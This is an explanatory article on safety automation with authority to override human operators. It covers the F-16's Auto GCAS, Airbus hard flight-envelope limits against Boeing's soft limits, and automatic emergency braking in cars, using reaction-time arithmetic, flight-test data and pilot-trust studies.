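# Automation given authority to override humans because people react too slowly

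## Who decides when there is no time to ask

Some safety systems take control from a vehicle's operator, or block the operator's commands, because the danger develops faster than people respond. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the US Air Force's F-16 fighter pulls the aircraft up when it is about to fly into the ground. The flight control computers on Airbus airliners since the A320 keep the aircraft inside its flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it can fly safely, even if the pilot's stick movement would take it outside. Automatic emergency braking, now common on new cars, applies the brakes when a collision is close and the driver has not reacted.

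All three raise the question of final authority, the power to decide what happens when person and machine disagree. Engineers have argued about it for roughly half a century, mostly in aviation. It now also comes up with artificial intelligence, in fields that rely on human review, where a person checks a machine's decision before it takes effect and can stop it.

The traditional advice in aviation is that people should check the machine more closely when the stakes are higher. McDaniel, a US Air Force researcher, gave a clear version of this advice in *Rules for Fighter Cockpit Automation*, from about 1988. He reserved the higher levels of automation for functions that are very reliable and not very critical. The pilot had to be able to override any automated function at will, and a critical one with a single control action. Only the pilot could decide to fire weapons. Before an automatic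 function could take over from a pilot who might have passed out, it had to query the pilot and get no answer. McDaniel cited the US aviation rule that makes the pilot in command the final authority over the aircraft's operation, and he wanted "no exceptions".

Yet in each of the three systems above, the machine was given control even though a mistake can kill people. Auto GCAS pulls the aircraft up without waiting for the pilot's consent. It has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*.

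McDaniel estimated in his paper that a pilot who continuously watches an automatic function can step in after about one second. A pilot who is busy with something else needs several seconds, because he has to notice that something is wrong, work out what has failed and decide what to do. In many situations, that is too long to save the aircraft. Crews do stop watching the automation. In 1972 an L-1011 airliner descended on autopilot into a Florida swamp while all three of its flight crew attended to a faulty warning light bulb, even though instruments and alarms indicated the descent.

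McDaniel concluded that automating a critical function frees none of a pilot's attention, because the pilot dares not leave it unattended. But he admitted that his rules did not fit every case. The Space Shuttle was inherently unstable and no pilot could fly it by hand, so its designers gave it four flight control computers that checked one another, plus a backup from a different contractor, instead of the manual controls another craft would have had. McDaniel also wrote that when a function fails and the pilot cannot recover quickly enough, the system has to put itself into a safe state until the pilot takes over, which is a small exception to the rule that the pilot decides.

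### From a warning to acting alone

Several steps lie between a machine that only warns and a machine that acts alone. The usual vocabulary for them comes from work on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control remote undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, and described ten levels at which a person and a computer can divide up a decision. In the shorter wording that later became standard, the levels run roughly like this:

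1. The person does everything without help.
2. The computer lists the possible actions.
3. It narrows the list to a few.
4. It recommends one action.
5. It carries out that action if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for that.
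10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

A collision warning in a car belongs near the bottom of this scale, because the driver still has to decide what to do and do it. At level 5 the machine acts only if a person consents, at level 6 it acts unless a person vetoes the action, and from level 7 upwards it acts alone. In an emergency, the step from 5 to 6 is a bigger change than it looks, because a person who is slow, distracted or unconscious blocks the action at level 5 by failing to answer but lets it go ahead at level 6.

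The scale is less helpful about final authority. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person learns afterwards. None of the ten levels describes a machine that acts at once and then gives way if the person objects, which is roughly how the F-16 system and most automatic brakes work. McDaniel complained that Sheridan's levels covered only decision-making and drew up his own scale for fighter cockpits. On his scale the pilot may disable even "total automation", so the person keeps final authority at the top level, unlike at the top of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. He also placed the Shuttle's flight control at level one, as a mere amplifier of the pilot's inputs, although the pilot could not fly without it. A level describes how the work is divided, but not who prevails when the person and the machine disagree.

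Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) revised the scheme in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* by splitting a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. They cared about the choice of level because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. In this model, a collision warning is highly automated in the first two stages and hardly at all in the last two, while automatic braking is highly automated in all four.

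Airbus's limits are still hard to place, even here. The pilot chooses the manoeuvre and the computers limit it, so both control the aircraft at once. Human-factors engineers call this sharing control, as opposed to trading it. It is probably best to treat the levels as a vocabulary rather than a measurement. Sheridan himself said in 2000 that he was surprised by how seriously people had taken them.

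### A time budget at 100 km/h

The time budget is the time between the first sign of danger and the last moment when action still works. For a car, it is easy to calculate. If the car is travelling at speed *v* towards an obstacle at distance *d*, and its brakes slow it at rate *a*, the braking distance is *v*²/2*a*. The budget is the time the car takes to cover the remaining distance at speed *v*, which is *d*/*v* − *v*/2*a*.

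A car travelling at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s) on a dry road, with brakes that slow it at 0.8 g (about 7.8 m/s²), needs about 49 m to stop once braking starts. If the driver takes 1.5 s to see the danger and get a foot onto the pedal, the car covers about 42 m before braking starts and stops after about 91 m. If an automated system brakes after 0.3 s, the car covers about 8 m first and stops after about 57.5 m.

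If a stationary lorry is 57.5 m ahead, the time budget is 0.3 s, which the automatic system just meets. The driver's car has braked for only 16 m when it reaches the lorry, so it is still travelling at about 82 km/h, with about two thirds of its original kinetic energy. The brakes are equally good in both cases, so the whole 33 m difference in stopping distance comes from the driver's extra 1.2 s of delay at 27.8 m/s.

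The problem remains at lower speeds. Below about 68 km/h, the automatic car stops in less distance than the driver covers before touching the brake. At 50 km/h, it stops after about 16.5 m, while the driver travels nearly 21 m before braking. If an obstacle stands where the automatic car would have stopped, the driver hits it at full speed.

The same arithmetic shows how much delay each step on the scale adds. Asking for consent gains nothing, because noticing a request, judging it and answering takes a driver at least as long as starting to brake. A veto gains little. If the system detects the lorry, gives the driver one second to object and then brakes, its total delay is 1.3 s. The vehicle then needs about 85 m to stop and hits the lorry at about 75 km/h. This saves less than 6 m, out of a possible 33 m. A window of 0.1 to 0.2 s would preserve most of the benefit, but it would be too short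 for anyone to use.

Unlike asking the driver, warning the driver adds no delay, because the warning can sound while the system prepares to brake. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's amended standard (NHTSA, 2024) requires new light vehicles from September 2029 to warn the driver with a sound and a visual signal, and to brake automatically when a collision is imminent. In track tests at up to 100 km/h, they must avoid touching the vehicle ahead.

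These figures are idealised. Drivers' reaction times vary, so one who reacts in 1.0 s hits the lorry at about 63 km/h, while one who is looking at a phone and needs 3 s hits it at 100 km/h. Real brakes take a moment to build up pressure. Manufacturers also tend to delay hard braking until a crash is very close, because braking for a danger that does not exist can itself cause a crash. The advantage on the road is therefore smaller than the example suggests, though its cause is the same.

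### What "override" means in each system

An override occurs when one party's command replaces the other's, and either the human or the automation can be the one overriding. The table shows what each can do to the other in the three systems.

| System | What triggers it | What it does | Can the person override it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 Auto GCAS | The predicted flight path leaves barely enough room to pull up | Rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and returns control to the pilot | Yes. The pilot can cancel the pull-up |
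| Airbus flight envelope protection | The pilot's command, or the aircraft's own motion, would take it past a set limit | Holds the aircraft at or inside the limit | No, not through the normal controls |
| Automatic emergency braking | Sensors detect an imminent collision and the driver has not braked enough | Applies the brakes | Usually. In many cars, firm steering or acceleration cancels the braking |

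The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system can take control from the pilot for a few seconds, but the pilot can override it. This works because a pilot who is alert enough to object can do so, while one who has lost consciousness under high acceleration won't interfere. The pilot keeps final authority but can use it only after the system has acted.

While its flight protections are working, an Airbus has final authority at the edge of its flight envelope. Even if a fully alert pilot pulls hard on the stick, the aircraft gives less than he asks for, and he cannot exceed this hard limit through the normal controls. Inside the envelope, he can fly as he likes. Boeing has generally preferred soft limits, which resist and warn but yield to a determined pilot.

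When a car brakes automatically, the driver typically has not braked at all, so the system is mostly overriding inaction. The driver can usually cancel the braking as it happens, but in the United States may not be able to switch the system off in advance. NHTSA does not allow manufacturers to fit a manual control whose only purpose is to turn automatic braking off, and in November 2024 it rejected their requests for one. It does allow the system to deactivate automatically in certain situations.

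The three systems also differ in how they work. The two aircraft systems follow fixed engineering rules and do not use machine learning, in which software picks up patterns from large numbers of examples. Auto GCAS compares a calculated escape path with a stored terrain map, and the Airbus computers compare measurements such as speed and angle with limits that engineers chose. Many braking systems do use machine learning to recognise cars and pedestrians in camera images, though the decision to brake may still rest on a conventional calculation of the time to impact. The aircraft systems are therefore good evidence about giving authority to machines, but weaker evidence about giving it to machines that learn.

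People draw opposite lessons from these cases. Some argue that once a machine measurably outperforms people, letting a person overrule it leads to avoidable deaths, and that as AI improves, human review will end in other critical fields for the same reason. Others argue that a person should keep the last word because machines fail in situations their designers did not foresee, and a good average record can hide such failures.

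## The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system

Auto GCAS is the best evidence for letting machines override humans, because some of the pilots it has rescued could not have acted. It is designed to prevent controlled flight into terrain, a crash in which a working aircraft hits the ground because the pilot does not notice the danger or cannot avoid it. In a fighter, a hard turn can drain so much blood from the brain that the pilot passes out. At night or in cloud, a pilot can lose track of which way is up and dive while feeling level. Pilots can also stop watching their height because they are fixated on a target or have too much to do.

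The US Air Force had 34 F-16 crashes of this kind between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths, according to DefenceTalk's *Partnership refines, integrates life-saving auto collision avoidance technology* (2012), a reprint of an Air Force news story. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which managed the development programme, attributes 75% of F-16 deaths and about half of lost aircraft to such crashes. Lockheed Martin, the F-16's manufacturer, puts the share of lost aircraft at 26% in *Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology*.

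### Why warnings were not enough

The Air Force tried warning pilots first. Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the laboratory, told Air Force Magazine that the F-16 had received six different warning systems and that its accident rate per flight hour had not changed. A warning can't help an unconscious pilot, and it does little for one who no longer knows which way to pull. Many warnings also came too early, when the pilot could see the ground and was about to pull up anyway. In *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria*, Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998) saw these nuisance warnings as the main limitation of the existing systems, because pilots quickly learned to ignore them. Some pilots switched the systems off.

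Engineers had been working on automatic recovery since 1984, using a modified F-16, but for a long time the project had little money or priority. In 2003 Pete Mapes, an Air Force colonel who was a pilot and physician, reviewed the accident study that had counted against the project. The study "did not have denominators", he told Shapiro in *Point of Recovery*, so he added the number of hours flown. He found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly to avoid the ground or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical failure. Some resistance was also cultural. In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, test pilots told Koltai, Ho and colleagues that some decision makers still believed good pilots don't crash and so don't need such a system.

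Based on flight tests with Swedish partners in 1997, the engineers also argued that better warnings would not solve the problem. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) describes the method. Pilots flew towards the ground in different conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort, then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. Earlier researchers had looked for a minimum comfortable height, but this team measured how much longer the pilot could have waited before even a hard pull-up would have been too late. This was about 1.5 seconds, and one equation fitted the results across different conditions. Pilots considered a system a nuisance if it stepped in earlier than that.

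An alert pilot needs at least 2 seconds to begin a proper recovery after a warning, but a warning that comes more than 1.5 seconds ahead annoys the pilot. No warning can therefore be useful without being annoying. Niedober and colleagues conclude that only an automatic recovery can avoid nuisance activations, which occur when an alert pilot is already handling a real approach to danger. Whitcomb and colleagues (2011), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, likewise argue that any further large reduction in accidents requires a system that flies the aircraft out of danger and then returns control.

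This argument is better than saying that computers react faster, because it applies to pilots who are awake and competent. But it depends on pilots' tolerance for early warnings as well as on their reflexes. If they accept warnings half a second earlier than they like, the gap closes for alert pilots, but warnings still can't save unconscious ones.

### From the terrain map to the pull-up

Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of ground heights. In flight, the system repeats the following steps continuously:

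1. It locates the aircraft over the map, using GPS and inertial navigation, which tracks position from the aircraft's own movements.
2. It scans the terrain that matters for the current manoeuvre, in an area shaped like a fan or a circle. It keeps only the highest point at each distance, which turns the landscape into a two-dimensional profile.
3. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. This includes a short delay, the roll and pull-up, and the climb afterwards, and it allows for the aircraft's weight, configuration and available thrust.
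4. It compares this path with the terrain profile, adding margins for errors in the map, the navigation and the prediction.
5. When the predicted path touches the profile, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g. Once the aircraft is clear of the ground, the pilot gets control back.

Auto GCAS checks whether a recovery would still work. A pilot attacking a ground target points the aircraft at the ground on purpose, so an alarm based on the current path would go off on every attack.

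The calculation is necessary because no single trigger height suits every dive. An aircraft that pulls up at a constant speed *v* from a dive at angle *γ* below the horizon, with a load of *n* g, loses a height of (*v*²/*g*) × ln[(*n* − cos *γ*)/(*n* − 1)], where ln is the natural logarithm. This ignores the time needed to roll upright. In a 5 g pull-up, an aircraft loses about 180 m from a 30-degree dive at 450 knots (232 m/s), and about 1,160 m from a 55-degree dive at 652 knots (335 m/s). A trigger set at 1,160 m would interrupt ordinary flying, but one set at 180 m would act far too late in the steeper dive. According to Air Force Magazine, the F-22 programme still chose a preset altitude over terrain scanning, though it kept the automatic recovery manoeuvres.

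The 1.5 seconds also became the error budget for the whole design. In the steep dive, the aircraft loses about 275 m of height per second, so the combined errors of the map, the navigation and the autopilot have to stay within roughly 410 m. Burns said her team designed the system to activate with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds left. Koltai and colleagues describe 1.5 seconds as the moment the system activates, but Burns's figures fit better with Niedober and colleagues' account, in which it is the earliest acceptable moment.

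### Preventing collisions comes third

The designers ranked three requirements, and preventing collisions came last:

1. Do no harm. The system must not make the aircraft lose controlled flight, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put them in danger.
2. Do not impede the pilot. It must allow low-level flying, close formation, air combat and attacks on ground targets.
3. Prevent collisions with the ground.

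There are good reasons for this order, though it seems strange for a system built to save lives. If the system fails to save a pilot, he is no worse off than he would be without it, unless he has come to rely on it. An unwanted pull-up can create a danger that did not exist, and it can happen on any flight, whereas real emergencies are rare. Pilots can also switch off a system that interferes with their flying, which leaves them unprotected.

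The requirement to do no harm mainly guards against false activations, where the system acts when there is no danger. Skoog (2009), the NASA project manager, explains in the presentation *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* that the system should manoeuvre only when it is reasonably certain not to make things worse. It therefore checks the integrity of its data before it acts. The designers accepted that it would sometimes do nothing in a real emergency so that it would act wrongly less often.

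Pulling up is a fairly safe default because it usually does little harm if the alarm was wrong. However, an aircraft that pulls up suddenly can hit another one above it, so the laboratory's separate system for preventing mid-air collisions chooses from nine manoeuvres, including one that pushes the nose down.

Unwanted pull-ups still happen. A test squadron pilot told Jaros (2016, *In the Seat With AGCAS*) that his squadron had three nuisance pull-ups in 1,000 hours of flying. He also said that many early complaints came from strafing, where the aircraft dives to fire its gun at a ground target. Strafing too slowly and at too shallow an angle will trigger a pull-up, as will strafing very fast and steeply. According to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*, engineers have adjusted the trajectory predictions, altitude buffers and recoveries to widen the protection and reduce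 nuisance activations.

### How the pilot overrides it

The pilot can cancel a pull-up at any point by pressing a switch on the control stick, which Jaros's interviewees call "paddling off". He can also pull harder than the autopilot. Burns told Air Force Magazine that the first pilot the system saved pulled 7 g and levelled off at 1,680 feet, about 1,300 feet higher than the automatic recovery would have. (The same article also gives the height of the first rescue as just over 500 feet, so these figures are approximate.)

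The pilot gets a chance to act before the system does. Two chevrons appear at the sides of the head-up display, the transparent screen in front of the pilot, and move towards each other as the danger grows. When they meet, the system takes over. A separate function, intended for pilots who realise they are disoriented, lets them start an automatic recovery themselves.

A drawback of leaving the pilot with final authority is that he can cancel the pull-up while disoriented. If he does not know he is disoriented, he may be convinced that the aircraft is level and that the pull-up is a mistake.

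### The flight tests

NASA says it led the team that flew the main tests, from autumn 2009 to August 2010. Skoog's plan covered speeds from 200 knots to the aircraft's maximum, dives of up to 90 degrees, and upright and inverted flight. The team would simulate every run first. The first real runs would leave the crew at least 4 seconds to recover by hand if the automation failed. For some runs that copied real accidents, the team would then reduce the margin to 3, 2 and finally 1.5 seconds, stopping the reductions sooner if the crew became uncomfortable. Controllers on the ground would watch altitude, dive angle and speed, and could call off a run.

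By Shapiro's account, the tests ended after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* reports more than 141 flight hours, which included dives based on typical F-16 accidents and low-level flights to check for nuisance activations. This is a strong result, but 1,670 recoveries without a failure can rule out a failure rate of one in a hundred, not one in ten thousand. The crews also expected the recoveries and flew working aircraft, so the tests are weaker evidence about unexpected faults than about the recovery itself.

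### The 2016 rescue

In May 2016 a student pilot training with the Arizona Air National Guard was in a practice dogfight with his instructor, Major Luke O'Sullivan. A turn of more than 8 g knocked the student out, and the aircraft went into a steep dive with its engine at full power. The speeds and heights below come from Jaros, except the lowest height, which comes from Shapiro.

| Moment | Height | Speed | Dive angle |
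|---|---|---|---|
| Student loses consciousness | 17,000 ft (5,180 m) | not given | not given |
| Instructor's first call to recover | 12,320 ft (3,760 m) | 587 knots | almost 50° |
| Second call, 2 seconds later | 10,800 ft (3,290 m) | 613 knots | 55° |
| Third call and automatic recovery, just under 2 seconds later | 8,760 ft (2,670 m) | 652 knots | not given |
| Lowest point | under 4,400 ft (1,340 m) | not given | not given |

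The aircraft lost about 1,330 m of height during the recovery. The formula above gives 1,160 m for the pull-up from a 55-degree dive, and the time needed to roll upright and build up the g-force probably explains most of the difference. The student regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled harder himself. Less than 30 seconds passed between the loss of control and full recovery.

O'Sullivan saw the danger and told the student what to do three times in about four seconds, which is more than any warning system could have done. It made no difference because the student, who was flying the aircraft, was unconscious. O'Sullivan did not know what had saved the student until they watched the head-up display recording after the flight.

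### The saves and the 98% figure

The number of rescues credited to the system has risen steadily. Shapiro reports four by mid-2016. The Air Force Research Laboratory counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved by July 2020, and later 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Lockheed Martin lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots on an undated page. These counts come from organisations that built the system, and they depend on judging what would have happened without it. That is easy when the pilot was an unconscious student but harder when the pilot might have pulled up in time.

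The number of pilots saved is plausible given the earlier accidents. The 24 deaths between 1992 and 2004 average just under two a year, as do the 11 pilots saved between September 2014 and July 2020. The comparison is rough, because the number of F-16s and the hours they flew changed, and not all of them had the system. But it suggests that the builders are not counting every pull-up as a rescue.

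Before the system entered service, the Air Force predicted that it would save 10 pilots, 14 aircraft and $530 million over the remaining life of the F-16 fleet. It saved more than 10 pilots within six years. Forecasts of the financial return varied. Skoog put it at 23 to 1, while Mapes calculated that each dollar spent would save $65 in aircraft.

The laboratory claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes this as a design figure, meaning that the system was intended to prevent up to 98% of historical incidents. It is therefore an estimate of how the system would have handled past accidents if it had been installed, switched on and working, not a measure of how far crashes have fallen in service.

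The system's observed results would be more convincing as a rate. Kevin Price, a retired F-16 pilot at the laboratory, said it had "essentially solved" ground collisions for the newer F-16s that carry it. Checking that claim would require comparing ground collisions per flying hour before and after the system was installed, on the same models of aircraft. Neither the laboratory nor Lockheed Martin sets its count of saves against flying hours, a step Mapes had to take to get the programme moving again.

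### Whether pilots came to trust it

Pilots can switch the system off, so it can save only those who accept it. Before it entered service, Koltai and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots who had flown with it. Most were comfortable with level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer acts and then informs the person. Some thought the system would be good for their colleagues but that they did not need it themselves. Niedober and colleagues surveyed 15 engineers, 80% of whom also chose level 7.

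The same interviews raised the worry that protection encourages risk. Three of the 15 pilots said that having Auto GCAS would change the way they flew, and one said he had flown lower more comfortably because of it. For this reason, the pilots disagreed about the chevrons, which help a pilot see a pull-up coming but could also help him judge how close to the ground he can go. These pilots had helped to develop the system, so they were probably more favourable than most.

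Lyons, Ho and others then followed ordinary F-16 pilots from 2015 to 2018. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, published the first year's results, and Lyons (2021), in *Trust Research in AFRL*, summarised all three years:

| | Surveyed | Interviewed | Trust | Activation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 142 | 168 | Varied, moderate at best | about 10% |
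| Year 2 | 100 | 131 | Moderate to high | around 20% |
| Year 3 | 77 | 103 | Very high and universal | about 34% |

The activation rate is apparently the share of pilots who had experienced an automatic pull-up. In the first year, pilots knew little about the system and early errors made them uncertain. Some units flew with it off, and some turned it off for formation flying. Lyons credits the change mainly to the system's performance and to stories of rescues, and calls the video of the 2016 rescue a tipping point. Pilots also became familiar with the manoeuvre by triggering it themselves in training. A new kind of nuisance activation caused concern in the second year, and a fix was on its way by the third.

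The trend is convincing, but the number of pilots surveyed nearly halved, so the later answers may come from a different mix of people. The laboratory was also studying trust in a system it had developed itself. High trust is not entirely good, since the test pilots' comments suggest that pilots who trust the system may fly lower. Lyons does not report in the summary whether they did.

### Crashes that still happened

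A ground collision counts against Auto GCAS only if the aircraft had the system and it was switched on. Koltai and colleagues heard gossip that the system didn't work, based on the crash of an aircraft that didn't have it. Two F-16 pilots died in ground collisions in late 2014, just as the Air Force was beginning to install the system. A pilot who knew them both, and whom the system had saved over the Mediterranean, wrote to the laboratory that it might have prevented their deaths.

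A harder case is the April 2018 crash of an F-16 from the Thunderbirds, the Air Force's display team. According to the U.S. Air Force investigation, the pilot reached 8.56 g in a split-S, in which the aircraft rolls upside down and pulls through a descending half loop. He lost consciousness for about five seconds and began to move the controls again roughly one second before impact, too late to recover. The aircraft was 57 degrees nose down. These circumstances closely resemble those of the 2016 rescue. The finding that the pilot lost consciousness does not settle whether the collision avoidance system was installed and switched on. The crash would be a serious failure of the system if it was, and an argument for using it more widely if it was not.

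The crash in Michigan in December 2020 points to a different limit. Captain Durwood Jones's aircraft lost GPS tracking shortly after take-off on a night training flight, and he decided to realign the navigation system in flight, according to Air Combat Command's *ACC releases Accident Investigation Board Report for F-16 Crash in the Hiawatha*. He became disoriented and did not recover. Investigators listed the degraded GPS and his fixation as contributing factors (U.S. Air Force, 2021).

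Jones flew for the Air National Guard, whose older F-16s were not due to receive Auto GCAS until 2020, so his aircraft may not have had it. Even if it did, a navigation failure at night could have distracted him and weakened the system's protection at the same time. Auto GCAS relies on the aircraft's position and is designed not to intervene when its data are unreliable.

### The F-35 and later versions

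The F-35 received Auto GCAS earlier than planned. Air Force Magazine had reported a target of around 2024, but Lockheed Martin finished flight testing in 2018, and the Air Force Research Laboratory says the system was in service in 2019. The F-35 programme office expects it to prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the life of the fleet, which Lockheed Martin puts at more than 3,200 aircraft. Both this number and the 98% figure are forecasts.

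A combined system that prevents both ground and mid-air collisions has been harder to introduce. The laboratory demonstrated it in flight on the F-16 in 2017, but it requires aircraft to constantly exchange their positions and speeds, and the military had no secure data link suitable for everyday use. The laboratory expected the F-35 to have the same problem after flight tests planned for 2022. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes the F-16's original ground-collision system as still being expanded and upgraded.

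## Airbus hard limits and Boeing's pilot override

A pilot cannot override Airbus's hard limits, however hard they pull, but can override Boeing's soft limits by pulling hard enough. Pilots and engineers have argued about which choice is right since the Airbus A320 entered service in 1988.

### What the stick does

In an older airliner, cables and hydraulic lines connect the pilot's controls to the moving surfaces on the wings and tail, so how far the pilot pulls determines how far the elevator moves. In a fly-by-wire airliner, computers process the pilot's stick movements and send electrical signals to the hydraulic actuators that move the surfaces. The A320 uses fly-by-wire for its elevators, ailerons and spoilers, but its rudder keeps a conventional connection.

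The computers turn stick movements into aircraft movements using a rule that Airbus calls a control law. In the A320's normal law, which applies as long as the system is working properly, moving the stick forwards or backwards commands a load factor, which is how many times the aircraft's own weight the wings carry, measured in g. Moving it sideways commands a rate of roll. If the pilot lets go, the aircraft roughly holds its path. The computers work out which control surfaces to move to produce what the pilot has commanded. This makes it easy to add a limit, because the engineers only have to write a maximum into the rule.

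Concorde had an earlier form of fly-by-wire, but Airbus extended protection to all the critical operating limits with the A320. That decision is most closely associated with Bernard Ziegler, a former military and test pilot who ran Airbus's engineering and was one of the pilots on the A320's first flight in February 1987. He thought computers could prevent accidents in which a crew stalls or overstresses a sound aircraft, and he kept to that view despite strong opposition from pilots' unions.

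### The limits in normal law

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) measured the angle-of-attack figures in this table for one A320 in its *Aircraft Accident Report* on the 2009 Hudson River landing. The other figures are the A320's standard limits.

| Protection | Limit on the A320 | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor | 2.5 g upwards and −1 g downwards with flaps up; 2 g and 0 g with flaps out | Overstressing the structure |
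| Bank angle | 67° with the stick held over; 33° once the pilot releases it | Overly steep turns and rolling upside down |
| Pitch | 30° nose up, less at low speed; 15° nose down | Climbing or diving too steeply |
| Angle of attack | Varies with flaps and weight; 11° with flaps up and 17.5° with flaps partly out on the Hudson flight | Stalling |
| High speed | Holds the aircraft close to its maximum operating speed of 350 knots or Mach 0.82 | Control problems and structural damage |
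| Low energy | Warns the crew and can add thrust automatically | Running out of speed |

The bank and load limits are effectively the same limit. An aircraft banked at angle *φ* needs 1/cos *φ* g to hold its height in a turn, or about 2.56 g at 67 degrees. If a pilot could bank further, the load limit would prevent the aircraft from holding its height.

The 2.5 g figure is the load the structure has to carry in service. Engineers add a 50% safety factor, so the aircraft should hold together up to about 3.8 g. Most of the argument about load factor is over who may use the range between these two limits.

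The angle-of-attack protection works differently from the others. Angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Lift increases with it up to a point, after which the airflow breaks away from the wing and the aircraft stalls. The computers handle this in stages:

1. At ordinary angles, the stick commands load factor as usual.
2. When the angle passes a threshold (8 degrees with flaps up on the Hudson flight), the stick starts to command the angle of attack itself.
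3. With the stick fully back, the aircraft goes to the highest permitted angle and stays there.
4. If the pilot lets go, the angle falls back to the threshold.

The NTSB states that the A320 cannot be stalled in normal law. A frightened pilot can therefore hold the stick all the way back, and the aircraft will fly close to its maximum lift.

### How a crew can lose the protections

Normal law stays active after any single system failure, according to Airbus, but several failures together can remove some or all of the protections. The A320 then changes to alternate law, which keeps the load factor limit but not the limits on bank and pitch. The protections against stalling and overspeed become weaker corrections that the pilot can override. In direct law, the last stage, no protection remains, and the stick's position sets the position of the control surfaces, much as in an older aircraft.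 An A320 in alternate law normally goes into direct law when the crew lowers the landing gear.

Airbus explains that in alternate law the pilot has to keep the aircraft's limits in mind and avoid overstress or overspeed himself. *Boeing versus Airbus*, a comparison for pilots on the website Flight Deck Friend, instead describes the hard limits as still holding in alternate law.

The aircraft usually drops out of normal law because of a failure in the computers, the hydraulics, the electrical supply or the sensors. Iced-over speed probes can be enough, because the computers need the airspeed to protect the aircraft from a stall or an overspeed. The pilots have no single switch for direct law, but they can force the aircraft out of normal law by turning off some of the units that supply air data. Regulators later made this an emergency procedure for blocked angle-of-attack sensors. Pilots can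 therefore get round the hard limit, but they would hardly have time to do so if they were about to hit a mountain.

A weakness of this design is that the protections are most likely to disappear when several things have already gone wrong, and the crew must then fly by hand under control laws it seldom uses. To reduce this problem, Airbus has been upgrading its older fly-by-wire aircraft since 2020 so that more alerts and protections remain in alternate law, and so that the autopilot can cope with sensor failures that would previously have made it disconnect. It has also added a backup speed, calculated from the angle of attack, weight and load factor, for when the normal speed sensors fail.

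### Airbus's case: the pilot can pull at once

Although hard limits restrict the pilot, Airbus defends them mainly as a way to get more out of the aircraft. It says they are meant to allow the best performance and control authority while minimising the risk of losing control or damaging the aircraft.

John Lauber, who then headed Airbus's safety office in Washington, defended this position to Aviation Today. He said the two biggest killers in airline flying were controlled flight into terrain and loss of control, and that Airbus had asked what fly-by-wire could do about them. Suppose a crew comes out of cloud and sees a hillside ahead. In a conventional aircraft, the pilot has to pull hard enough to clear the hill without stalling or breaking something. He has to feel his way towards these limits because he has probably never flown near either one. A typical airline pilot may rarely exceed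 1.25 g in a whole career. In an Airbus, he pulls the stick straight back to the stop, and the aircraft pitches up to its best angle of attack, retracts the speed brakes and applies take-off thrust.

The value of pulling at once is easy to estimate. If an aircraft in level flight pulls *n* g, it rises by about ½(*n* − 1)*gt*² in *t* seconds. At 2.5 g that is 66 m after three seconds. A pilot whose aircraft lets him pull 3 g rises 88 m in the same time, provided he gets to 3 g just as quickly. If he takes 0.4 seconds longer because he is wary of the limit, the two aircraft are level after three seconds. If he takes a full second longer, he has risen only 39 m. The extra half g is worth having, but a small hesitation uses it up. *Aviation Today* puts the difference between surviving and hitting the ground at about 100 feet (30 m) in most such accidents, so either effect could matter. (Real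 aircraft take time to build up the load, which this sum ignores.)

Speed also limits how many g the pilot can pull. At a speed *V*, a wing can produce at most (*V*/*V*s)² g before it stalls, where *V*s is the stall speed in level flight. An airliner that stalls at 150 knots with its flaps up needs about 237 knots to reach 2.5 g and about 335 knots to reach 5 g. At 250 knots, a common speed limit below 10,000 feet, it can reach about 2.8 g. Near the ground, the 2.5 g limit therefore usually restricts the pilot very little, because the wing would stall at only slightly more than 2.5 g. The limit restricts the pilot more in a fast dive from high altitude, where the wing could produce far more than 2.5 g.

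### Boeing, the pilots' union and human-centred automation

Boeing's first fly-by-wire airliner, the 777, entered service in 1995. Its soft limits warn the pilot with sounds and displays and make the controls heavier, and one guarded switch gives the pilot direct control of the aircraft. Flight Deck Friend quotes Boeing's design philosophy that the pilot is "the final authority" for the operation of the aeroplane. It also gives a more practical reason, which is that the 777 would behave in a familiar way for pilots moving from the many older Boeing aircraft in service. Airbus had a similar commercial motive, as its hard limits make aircraft of very different sizes feel the same to fly, which makes training cheaper.

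Ron Rogers argued against hard limits in the same *Aviation Today* article. Rogers flew the A320 and directed aircraft evaluation for the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the largest pilots' union in the United States. He answered the worry that pilots might break the aircraft by saying that "aircraft structural integrity is more severely compromised by terrain impact". In his view, a pilot about to hit a mountain should be allowed to risk damaging the wings.

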